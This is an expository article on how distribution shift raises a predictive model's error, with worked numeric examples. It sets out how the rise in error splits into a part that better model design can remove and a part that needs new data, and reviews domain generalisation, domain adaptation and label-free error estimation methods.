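# How much of the error caused by distribution shift can model design correct, and how much needs new data

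## Why a model's error rises when the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that a predictive model learns from and the data that people later apply it to. It usually makes the predictions worse. For example, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on US census records of West Virginia residents to predict whether a person has a job. The model was right for 70% of West Virginians outside the training set and 61% of Maryland residents.

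The model was the same in both tests, so the difference in accuracy has to come from the people. Marylanders tend to have more schooling than West Virginians, schooling affects employment, and the model had no information about schooling. When Cai and colleagues added educational attainment to the West Virginia records and trained again, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They had deliberately withheld the education column to check whether their method for tracing a drop in accuracy to its cause pointed towards a missing variable. The recovery therefore shows that one missing column can account for a whole drop, but not how often that happens.

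Similar drops occur in ordinary use. Cai and colleagues cite the sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals use from Epic, a vendor of hospital record software. Outside researchers found that the model did "substantially worse" in practice than Epic had claimed.

When a model's error rises because the data have changed, its developers can change the model and keep the data they have, or they can collect new data. How much of the extra error each remedy removes depends on what differs between the population the model was trained on and the one it is used on.

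### Expected error in two populations

X is the model's input for a case, such as a person's age, and Y is the outcome it has to predict. The source distribution P is the population of (X, Y) pairs that supplies the training data. The target distribution Q is the population on which people use or test the model. Here P is West Virginia and Q is Maryland. A domain is one setting with its own distribution, such as a state in this example. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, a domain can be a hospital or a wildlife camera. A training set may pool several domains.

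A loss function ℓ scores each prediction. The simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error of a model f is its average loss over a whole distribution:

$$R_P(f) = E_P[\ell(f(X), Y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = E_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, a model's error is the share of its answers that are wrong. For the employment model, this is about 30% on the source data and 39% on the target data. Its error inflation is the difference, nine percentage points, or the ratio, 1.3.

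Nobody can compute an expected error exactly, because nobody has the whole population. Ordinary training instead picks the model with the lowest average loss on the n examples in hand, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and with several training domains it simply pools them. The justification is that an average over a large sample from P should lie close to the expected error on P. Nothing in that reasoning concerns Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, makes the omission explicit by writing

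$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. A bigger sample from P gives a better hold on the first term and, without further assumptions, no guarantee about the second.

### What can change between source and target

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs X changes, but the relationship between X and the outcome Y stays the same. Cai and colleagues built an example by training a model to predict employment on a sample that over-represented people aged 25 or under, as a survey near a college campus might, and then applying it to the general population. Most young people are still in school, so their employment status is easier to predict than that of older people, who make up more of the general population.

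A model's error can rise simply because the mix of groups in the data changes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of young people and 30% of older ones. If 80% of the people in the source data are young, its error there is 14%. If only 20% of those in the target data are young, its error rises to 26%, even though its error on each group is unchanged. Part of that increase may be impossible to remove because older people may be harder to predict, and part may come from training on too few of them.

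Under conditional shift, the way Y depends on X changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so a household in one state may receive food stamps while a household with the same recorded attributes in another state does not. A model that has learned one state's rules will be wrong about some households in another state, however many examples it had from the first.

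The employment case is also a conditional shift, though no rule changed at the border. If U is a variable that the model lacks, then

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, U=u)\, P(U=u \mid X)$$

and the left side can move between states even when $P(Y \mid X, U)$ does not, because the mix of U has moved. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Take people who look identical on the recorded inputs, and suppose that in both states 70% of the graduates among them have jobs and 40% of the non-graduates do. If 20% of the group are graduates in West Virginia and 50% in Maryland, the employed share is 46% in the first state and 55% in the second. A model without the education column does best in West Virginia by guessing "no job" for everyone in the group, which is wrong 46% of the time. The same guess in Maryland is wrong 55% of the time.

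With enough labelled records from Maryland, the model would learn to switch its guess, and its error there would fall to 45%. Adding the education column would lower the Maryland error to 35%, because the model could then predict a job for graduates and no job for everyone else, which is the best rule in both states. No change of architecture would let a model learn that rule from records that lack education data.

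Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that missing variables of this sort make conditional shift common in tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a census). They expect less of it in image recognition, where a person assigns the label by looking at the same picture the model receives. Their revised study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers 172 pairs of distributions from tabular datasets and finds that conditional shift is the most common kind, although machine-learning research concentrates on covariate shift.

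Missing support means that the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. An employment model whose training data include nobody over 25 will still return a prediction for a fifty-year-old, but nothing in those data can show whether the prediction is reliable. Formally, this is an extreme covariate shift, with P(x) equal to zero where Q(x) is not. It is useful to name it separately because the remedies differ. A modeller can give older people more weight if they are rare in the sample, but not if they are absent from it.

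Real shifts mix these types. Reddy and colleagues point out that when an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in that variable's distribution can simultaneously alter the distributions of the inputs and the outcome and the relation between them.

The term "covariate shift" can also be misleading. Zhao describes a toy problem in which one "core" feature determines the label in every domain, while a second feature agrees with the label most of the time in the training domains. ERM may rely on the second feature because it is easier to exploit. An animal recogniser, for example, might rely on the vegetation behind the animal at a particular camera. When the cameras change, the shift counts as covariate shift because the core feature still determines the label, but it affects a model that relies on the background as if the rule had changed. A different training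 method may help in this case, provided the training domains differ enough to expose the shortcut.

### What the learner has from the target

Two research fields address these problems, and they differ in what data the model may train on. In domain generalisation, the model trains on data from one or more source domains, usually several, and none from the target. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that trains on sketches, cartoons and paintings and is tested on photographs. In domain adaptation, the model also trains on some data from the target, most often inputs without labels. For the employment model, domain generalisation would mean training on West Virginia, Ohio and Virginia with no records from Maryland. Domain adaptation would add Maryland records, perhaps with the employment column blank.

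The difference matters because it determines what each learner must assume. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, note that a learner without any target data must assume that some statistical regularity holds across training and test domains, and that each algorithm in the field assumes a different one. Unlabelled target inputs let the learner measure how the distribution of inputs has changed, but on their own they don't show whether the relation of Y to X has changed too.

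Target data can also enter through tuning. Researchers must choose the learning rate and other settings, and the obvious way is to pick those that perform best on labelled examples from the target. A method tuned this way is no longer domain generalisation in the strict sense. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this kind of tuning oracle selection, limit it to 20 queries per algorithm, and do not accept it as a valid way to run a benchmark.

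### Model design and data collection

Model design is any change to the architecture, objective, weighting, augmentation or tuning that leaves the available examples and features unchanged. Data collection adds information, through more examples, more domains, new features, data from the target distribution, or pretrained weights that carry information from other data. In doubtful cases, a change counts as data collection if it brings in observations that the training set lacked, so a new assumption alone counts as model design.

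Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs. By this test it is design, because a programmer who mirrors a picture of a dog has not observed a new dog, only assumed that a mirrored dog is still a dog. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also treat augmentation as prior knowledge. On a benchmark where the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles, they do not allow rotation as an augmentation, because they already know that the domains differ by rotation. A hand-written simulator also counts as design, but pictures from a generative model trained on other photographs do not, because those photographs are observations.

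Replacing random starting weights with pretrained ones counts as a change of data, because pretrained weights summarise a large body of earlier data. This is the case most likely to cause argument, since downloading weights feels like choosing a model. Zhao represents pretraining as exposure to a mixture of many distributions, which helps partly by covering more of what the target may contain. Replacing a small network with a larger one counts as a change of design if both start from weights trained on the same images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network, whereas most earlier work on two of their datasets had used the smaller ResNet-18, so a comparison with that work has to separate the effects of design and data.

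Labelled target examples count as data, even if they are used only for tuning. So do unlabelled target inputs, even if they cost little. Some familiar methods therefore combine design with data. Reweighting, for example, gives each training example a weight proportional to Q(x)/P(x), so that the source sample resembles the target. The weighting is design, but estimating the ratio requires a sample of target inputs or some other knowledge of their distribution.

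We count new features as data because someone has to collect them. The employment model recovered its accuracy in Maryland without training on any records from Maryland, but someone had to ask the West Virginians about their schooling, so we attribute the recovery to new data. A column computed from existing columns, however, counts as design.

Other authors divide the interventions differently. Liu and colleagues come close to the division used here, separating algorithmic from data-based interventions and putting both new features and target samples in the second group. Cai and colleagues use "modeling interventions" for reweighting, adding a missing variable and collecting new samples. The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts domain generalisation methods into data manipulation, representation learning and learning strategy, with augmentation in the first class, and *Bridging Domain Generalization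 to Multimodal Domain Generalization via Unified Representations* (2025) still uses the same three classes. This is a reasonable way to organise algorithms by the part of training they change, but it is a poor guide to spending, because many of the successes credited to "data" methods involved no data collection.

Separating the error that model design can correct from the error that needs new data helps a team decide how to spend a fixed budget. The team can pay for engineers' time and computing, or for surveys, labels and access to records, and it needs to know how much error each option would remove for the money. If a paper credits a new architecture with a gain that came from its pretrained weights, a team that trains the architecture from scratch will not get that gain.

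The age experiments of Cai and colleagues show that the better remedy can change while the task stays the same. When young people were over-represented in the training data, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, training on new samples from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. These were separate experiments, so the figures can't be used to rank the two remedies. They do show that a team in the first situation would not have needed a new survey, provided it already had a sample of the general population to calculate the weights from.

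Work on domain generalisation often assumes that data collection is unrealistic. *WILDS* observes that a training set spanning every domain of interest is often infeasible, and the survey by Wang and colleagues calls it expensive or even impossible. This is surely right for a product that will go to thousands of unknown hospitals. But a team about to install a model in one known hospital needs records from that hospital only, and may be able to afford a few hundred. It still has to decide which data to buy. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, give the example of a psychologist who can run an experiment on an online platform or pay more for a representative sample of the population of interest.

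## Measuring the rise in error and the part that could be removed

The rise in error from source to target is a poor guide to how much error a team could remove. Part of the rise may come from cases that no model would get right, and a model that already had high error on the source has less room to get worse.

Take an invented example. Cases belong to group A or group B. Group A makes up 90% of the source and 30% of the target, and group B makes up the rest. The model is wrong on 5% of A and 20% of B wherever it meets them, so its error is

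$$R_P(f) = 0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 6.5\%, \qquad R_Q(f) = 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 15.5\%$$

Suppose also that the best attainable errors are 5% on A and 8% on B. The reference model, the best model of the same class that could be trained with plentiful labelled target data, then has a target error of 7.1%. The best model for the source has a source error of 5.3%.

### Difference, ratio and relative regret

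Error inflation in the example is 9.0 percentage points as a difference and 2.4 as a ratio. Relative regret leaves the source out and compares the model with the reference model $f_Q^*$ on the target:

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{R_Q(f)}{R_Q(f_Q^*)} - 1$$

Here it is 15.5/7.1 − 1, or 118%. Liu and colleagues use this measure to compare shifts in census and traffic data.

Inflation can fall when a model gets worse. If the invented model erred on 15% of A instead of 5%, its source error would rise to 15.5% and its target error to 18.5%. Inflation would drop from 9.0 points to 3.0, so anyone who looked only at inflation would call the worse model more robust.

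The ratio has the same fault, and it also doesn't show how many mistakes were added. An error rate that rises from 1% to 2% doubles, as does one that rises from 20% to 40%, but in 10,000 cases the first rise adds 100 mistakes and the second adds 2,000. The ratio also depends on whether one counts mistakes or right answers. The invented model makes 2.4 times as many mistakes on the target, but its accuracy falls by only about a tenth, from 93.5% to 84.5%.

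Relative regret reflects the spoiled model's failure correctly, rising to 161%. But it too hides the absolute size of the gap. A model with 2% error against a best possible 1% has a relative regret of 100%, while a model with 40% error against a best possible 30% has only 33%, even though the first gap is one percentage point and the second is ten. Calculating relative regret also requires the reference model's error, which a team rarely knows at the start.

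### What the rise in error consists of

Write $f_P^*$ for the best model of the class on the source. Adding and subtracting the two best errors gives

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{[R_Q(f) - R_Q(f_Q^*)]}_{\text{target excess error}} - \underbrace{[R_P(f) - R_P(f_P^*)]}_{\text{source excess error}} + \underbrace{[R_Q(f_Q^*) - R_P(f_P^*)]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

This is only algebra, so it holds for every model and every kind of shift. For the two invented models, it works out as follows.

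| | Original model | Spoiled model |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 6.5% | 15.5% |
| Target error | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Inflation (points) | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Target excess error (points) | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| Source excess error (points) | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Difference in difficulty (points) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

For the original model, the 9.0-point rise in error equals the target excess error of 8.4 points, minus the source excess error of 1.2 points, plus 1.8 points that arise because group B is harder even for the best model and makes up more of the target than of the source. The spoiled model looks so steady because its source excess error is subtracted when calculating the rise.

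Only the target excess error can be corrected. In the example, that is 8.4 of the 15.5 points of target error, and the other 7.1 would remain after perfect retraining. All 8.4 points come from group B, where the model's error rate is 20% and could be reduced to 8%. The identity doesn't show why the model does badly on B. The training set may have had too few B cases, or the rule for B may be different in the target, and finding out requires a separate diagnosis.

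The size of the target excess error also depends on the allowed models and features. In the earlier employment example with invented numbers, the target excess error in Maryland is 10 percentage points (55% against 45%) for a team that must keep its present columns, and 20 points (55% against 35%) for a team that can ask people about their schooling. New features can reduce error that would otherwise be counted as difficulty, so a figure for the removable part means little without the model class and features used to calculate it.

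Subtracting difficulty also matters in training. Distributionally robust optimisation picks the model whose worst error over a set of distributions is lowest. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) constructs a case with two distributions, one free of noise and the other a fair coin, for which no prediction can get the error below 0.25. The robust method concentrates on the coin, where little improvement is possible, and its worst excess error over the two distributions is 0.21. A method that directly minimises the worst excess error reduces it to 0.03.

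### Estimating the reference model's error

The cleanest estimate comes from training a second model with the source model's architecture on an equal number of labelled target examples, then testing both models on the same target data. *WILDS* considered this comparison but used it for none of its ten datasets, because it did not have enough target data. For four datasets, it instead trained on a mixture, replacing part of the source training set with target examples while keeping the set about the same size, and tested on target data.

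One of the four tasks is finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, with European fields as the source and North American fields as the target. The model trained on a mixture of both reached an accuracy of 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained on the source alone. The 13.7-point gap is an estimate of the target excess error. It is probably too low, because a model that has to fit both continents may do worse in North America than one trained only on North American fields.

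For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, *WILDS* compared accuracy at the training hospitals (93.2%) with accuracy at a new one (70.3%). The 22.9-point gap is inflation, which includes any difference in difficulty between the hospitals. It therefore doesn't show that the hospital model has more removable error than the wheat model, even though *WILDS* reports both gaps in the same column. Inflation is a fair substitute for removable error when source and target are equally hard. *WILDS* argues that this holds for its wildlife photographs, which come from a large number of cameras divided at random between training and test.

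Medical statisticians make a similar separation. They often judge a risk model by its c-statistic, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. The c-statistic falls when the patients at a new hospital are more alike, even if every coefficient in the model is correct. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* therefore compares the observed c-statistic with the value expected at the new hospital if the model were correct, and with the value after refitting the model to the new hospital's patients. The refitted model serves as a reference model.

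A team that can't train a reference model can still estimate a lower bound on the target excess error. If another model of the same class has lower error on the target, the excess error is at least the difference between the two models' target errors.

### When target labels are few

Cai and colleagues describe a common situation in which a team has enough labelled Maryland records to evaluate a model but too few to train one. Such a team can measure inflation only roughly and cannot measure the target excess error. Suppose it labels 200 random target cases in the two-group example and finds 31 mistakes, an error rate of 15.5%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 11% to 21%. With a source error of 6.5%, inflation could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 points. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take roughly 5,000 labels.

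The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, fails on very small samples. If a model makes no mistakes in 20 cases, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Yet a model with a true error of 15.5% will make no mistakes in 20 cases about one time in thirty. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, has the same problem, because resampling 20 right answers always yields 20 right answers. For the same 20 cases, Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 16%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a study of tests of language models, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) found both the textbook interval and the bootstrap unreliable on small samples, and Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones much more reliable. They also warn that test questions are often correlated. Records from the same hospital ward can be correlated too, so 200 of them give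 the hospital less information than 200 from all its wards.

Unlabelled cases can narrow the interval. In prediction-powered inference, an analyst uses a model to guess the missing labels, computes the error rate from those guesses, and corrects it by the guesses' average mistake on the labelled cases. But the labelled and unlabelled cases may come from different populations. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between estimating the error on the labelled population, on the unlabelled one, and on both together. An analyst can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample of cases from the target population.

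### When there are no target labels

Without labels from the target, any estimate of the rise in error, or of the part that could be removed, depends on an assumption about the shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed if the target can differ from the source in arbitrary ways.

The most common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the relation of Y to X has not changed. Under this assumption, importance weighting estimates the target error by reweighting the labelled source cases to match the target. In the two-group example, the weights are 1/3 for A and 7 for B, and the weighted source error equals the true target error of 15.5%. If the relation for B had changed so that the model erred on 30% of B in the target, the true error would be 22.5%, but the estimate would still be 15.5%. Large weights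 also make the estimate noisy, because it then depends on a few source cases. *Entropic Projection Alignment* reduces this noise by finding the distribution closest to the source that matches selected statistics of the target. Its estimates of target error were 30–70% better than those of earlier methods.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Average thresholded confidence, for example, uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold, and takes the share of target cases above it as the predicted accuracy. This works as long as the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same, but a shift often changes it.

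Disagreement between models is another signal. When two models give different answers to the same case, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half their rate of disagreement. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, because two models that learned the same shortcut will make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can even rise while predictions are consistently wrong. It adds a foundation model, a large model with broad pretraining, as another source of predictions to compare. This generally improved the error estimates, though the method then also relies on the foundation model's training data.

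Agreement can still predict accuracy if source and target accuracy are correlated across models. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested more than 100,000 models on over 60 shifts in vision and language and usually found a close linear relation. This relation is often much weaker in tabular data. Liu and colleagues found that a straight line explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy under an artificial covariate shift in age, but 4% when models trained on traffic accidents in California were tested on those in Oregon.

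Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to get an upper bound on the error. They train a second classifier g, the critic, to agree with the model f on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(f, g) = \Pr_Q[f(X) \neq g(X)] - \Pr_P[f(X) \neq g(X)]$$

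If the true labels replaced g in this formula, Δ would be exactly the inflation. The true labels are unknown, but nobody chose them to make f look bad, whereas the critic's whole purpose is to do so. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

$$R_Q(f) \le \hat{R}_P(f) + \hat{\Delta}(f, g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P + 4 n_Q)\log(1/\delta)}{2\, n_P n_Q}}$$

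where the hats mark averages over samples of $n_P$ source and $n_Q$ target cases. With 2,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the square root alone adds 7.6 points.

The assumption can fail because some adaptation methods train a network so that its internal features look alike on source and target, which leaves a critic that works from those features little room to disagree on one and not the other. Conditional shift is a more basic problem. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) gives a general form of the bound with an extra term for the lowest combined error that one classifier can reach on both populations. Computing this term requires target labels, so both papers set it to zero. That is reasonable for photographs of dogs, but when two states have different rules for food stamps, no single classifier is right in both, and the term is not zero.

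Mishra and Liu also tighten the bound. Where source and target inputs overlap, the original critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on similar cases, which makes the bound looser than necessary. Their version, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), doesn't reward disagreement in the overlap, on the assumption that the model does no worse there on target cases than on source cases. They compared the methods on the image benchmarks Rosenfeld and Garg had used and on one set of online comments. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target features look alike, and both disagreement methods use the network's output scores.

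| Method | Average distance from the true accuracy (points) | Shifts on which it did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |

An unbiased estimate would overstate accuracy about half the time, whereas the confidence methods overstated it on 71% to 90% of shifts. The disagreement bounds rarely overstate accuracy, but they are typically 12 points off, which is too loose to measure an inflation of nine points. They are more useful as a warning against deploying a model.

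*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of label-free prediction, covering ten predictors, 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. It excluded methods that train additional models, so the results do not cover the two disagreement bounds. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across models, and counted a predictor as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. Nine of the ten predictors were effective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, with artificial corruptions added, but none was effective on two sets of wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

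Agreement between models had a correlation of 0.99 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures but −0.64 on the Camelyon17 hospital images. Choosing the model with the best score on Camelyon17 would therefore tend to pick a bad one. The predictors also did badly on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently misclassify blond men. Even a perfect rank correlation would show only that a predictor orders the models correctly. Every estimate could be 20 points too optimistic without changing the ranking, so these results are weak evidence of how well any predictor measures inflation.

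### Mistakes that distort the measurement

A model can look worse on new test data because the data is harder. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to replicate ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original. To try to match the difficulty of the original pictures, they showed each candidate picture to about ten people, recorded the share who accepted its label, and chose pictures with the same distribution of shares as the original.

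In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the flaw to the candidate pictures, which were on average less clear than ImageNet's. A candidate's high acceptance rate from ten judges was therefore more likely to be luck, just as a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row and look like a two-headed one. When 40 people judged each picture, average acceptance was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for the replica. After the researchers corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

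*WILDS* reports a harder target in records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Error differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups and locations with the worst results did not reduce the differences, which suggests that the records there are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. In the terms of the identity, the target excess error was close to zero.

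Leaked test data lower the measured error, which makes inflation look smaller if the leak is in the target data and larger if it is in the source data. Suppose that a tenth of the target test cases in the two-group example were also in the training set and the model had memorised them. Its measured target error would be 13.95% instead of 15.5%, and the target excess error would fall from 8.4 points to about 6.9. The same leak in the source data would lower the measured source error to 5.85%. Leaks are hard to rule out when a model uses pretrained weights, because the pretraining data may include a public test set.

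Repeated use of a test set is a milder form of leakage, since researchers keep the changes that happen to score well on it. Miller checked for this by rebuilding the test set of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, and found no sign of overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. Overfitting to the test set therefore does not explain the large drops that Miller saw on text from other sources.

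An undertrained reference model makes the removable part look too small. Suppose the team in the two-group example trains its reference on too few B cases, so that it errs on 12% of B instead of 8%. The reference error rises to 9.9%, the target excess error appears to be 5.6 points, and the other 2.8 points are wrongly counted as difficulty. *WILDS* has a slight bias of this kind because it tuned its comparison models for performance on shifted data rather than for the setting in which it tested them.

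*Align and Distill* (2024) documents a larger case in object detection, where researchers compare adaptation methods with a model trained only on source data and an "oracle" trained on labelled target data. Earlier work used image augmentation and weight averaging in the adaptation methods but not in these two models. Adding both techniques to the source-only model raised its score on foggy street scenes by 7.2 points of average precision, although it was not trained on any foggy scenes from the target. The oracle also improved. The earlier comparisons had therefore attributed gains from ordinary training to adaptation and underestimated the attainable score.

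## What theory says no model can remove

A team with plenty of source data and no target labels may want to know how much of the target excess error the best choice of model could remove. An upper bound limits how badly a given model can do on the target. A lower bound gives an error that every learner risks, including those not yet invented, so it is the better guide to when the team needs new data.

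### The Ben-David bound

Much of the later theory builds on an upper bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to yes-or-no predictions. Let H be the class of models under consideration, such as all linear classifiers. For every model f in H,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q) + \lambda$$

After the source error comes half the divergence, which measures how much the inputs differ, as far as models in H can detect it:

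$$\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q) = \sup_{h, h' \in H} \big| \Pr_P[h(X) \neq h'(X)] - \Pr_Q[h(X) \neq h'(X)] \big|$$

Any two models in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of models. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy is a narrower version in which one model in the pair is always f.

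Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier is right 75% of the time on an equal mixture, half the divergence is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so the bound allows the target error to be at least 50 percentage points above the source error.

The last term is the smallest combined error that any single model in the class has on the two populations:

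$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H} \, [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$$

Rosenfeld and Garg, and later Mishra and Liu, set this term to zero because they had no target labels. When it is large, source data alone is unlikely to yield a good target model.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that attains λ. The target error of f is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which f and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on the source is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

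The bound works poorly for numerical estimates. For a team with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each population and linear classifiers on nine features, the theorem's allowance for sampling error in the divergence is 57 points at 95% confidence.

### Features that look alike across domains

One way to try to lower the bound is to train a network whose internal features have the same distribution on source and target inputs, while keeping the source error low. Domain-adversarial training does this by training the network against a second one that learns to distinguish the two domains. If it works, the divergence between the feature distributions falls to zero. But λ also has to be recalculated for models that use only those features, and it may be larger than before.

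*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input variable, x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right everywhere, so λ is 0. Suppose a model uses the feature x + 1 for negative inputs and x − 1 for positive ones. Source and target features are then both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is 0. However, the label is 1 above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target, so any prediction based on the feature is wrong in exactly one of the two domains. The model's two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and if it has no source error, it is wrong about every target case.

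The bound is 100% both before and after the change of features. It comes entirely from the divergence with the original inputs, because the two ranges do not overlap, and entirely from λ with the new features. But the lowest target error that a model with no source error can reach rises from 0% to 100%.

The new feature fails because it discards the sign of the input, which the model needed. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses this kind of information loss, which occurs when the input can't be reconstructed from the features. The loss can be worse for the target than for the source, because training checks that the features still predict source labels but can't check this for the target.

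Matching features also does harm when the outcome is more common in one population. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients at the source hospital and 30% at the target hospital. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model predicts the disease equally often at both. At each hospital, the predicted rate can differ from the true rate by no more than the model's error there. Because the true rates are 20 points apart, the two errors must add up to at least 20 points. A model with 5% error at the source hospital then has at least 15% at the target hospital. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound for every method that learns invariant features. They also mention that such methods worked in several applications but failed to transfer from MNIST to SVHN, two sets of digit images.

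### The design limit

None of this yet shows how much error is out of reach of every method. For that, consider all the targets that a team can't rule out. Let 𝒬 be the set of target distributions compatible with the source data, with any unlabelled target inputs the team has, and with a stated assumption about the shift. The design limit is the smallest worst-case excess error that any learner can guarantee over this set:

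$$\text{design limit} = \inf_{A} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; E\big[ R_Q(A(D)) - R_Q(f_Q^*) \big]$$

Here D is the available data, A(D) is the model that learner A produces from it, and $f_Q^*$ is the reference model for target Q. The infimum runs over every architecture, objective, weighting scheme, augmentation and tuning procedure.

A simple case shows that the limit can be well above zero. Suppose 20% of target inputs lie in a region U that never occurs in the source, as with the employment model trained on nobody over 25. Suppose also that everyone in U has the same label, either 0 or 1, that nothing in the data or the assumptions favours either label, and that the reference model could fit both possibilities.

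*Proof.* The learner receives the same data whichever labelling is true, so its predictions cannot depend on which one it is. Let q be the average share of cases in U for which it predicts 1. If the true label is 1, U contributes 0.2 × (1 − q) to its target error. If the true label is 0, U contributes 0.2 × q. The two contributions add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. The reference model makes no errors in U under either labelling. The learner's worst-case excess error is therefore at least 10 points. ∎

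The proof holds for any architecture and any size of source sample. A learner that tosses a coin for each case in U reaches the limit exactly, if it predicts as well as the reference model everywhere else. A learner that always predicts 1 in U has an excess of 0 points if the guess is right and 20 if it is wrong. Real networks are more like the second learner because each extrapolates in a definite way. Changing the architecture can change the guess and may greatly improve results on one particular target, but it does not lower the worst case below 10 points.

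If a team has good reason to be 90% sure that the label in U is 1, predicting 1 gives an expected excess of 2 points, which it may sensibly accept, but the worst case is still 20. If the team is certain, that assumption removes one of the two targets from 𝒬 and the limit falls to zero. The limit therefore always depends on an assumption, and a stronger assumption lowers it but is more likely to be false.

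Labels from U remove the ambiguity without any such bet. In this example, one correct label is enough, because all cases in U share it. If U instead consisted of ten equal parts, each with its own unknown label, a label from one part would settle only that part. After labelling one case from each of seven parts, the team would still have a limit of 3 points. Unlabelled target inputs don't settle any labels, but they show that U exists and how large it is, so the team knows which cases to label.

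### Assumptions that do not help

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked which assumptions let a learner get arbitrarily close to the best model in its class, given enough labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They examined a small divergence, a small λ and covariate shift.

The upper bound implies that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for even ordinary ERM to do well on the target. If either condition is missing, assuming covariate shift does not make up for it. For every learner and every sample size, there is then a target on which the learner has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on about half the cases or more, even though some model in the class has almost no error.

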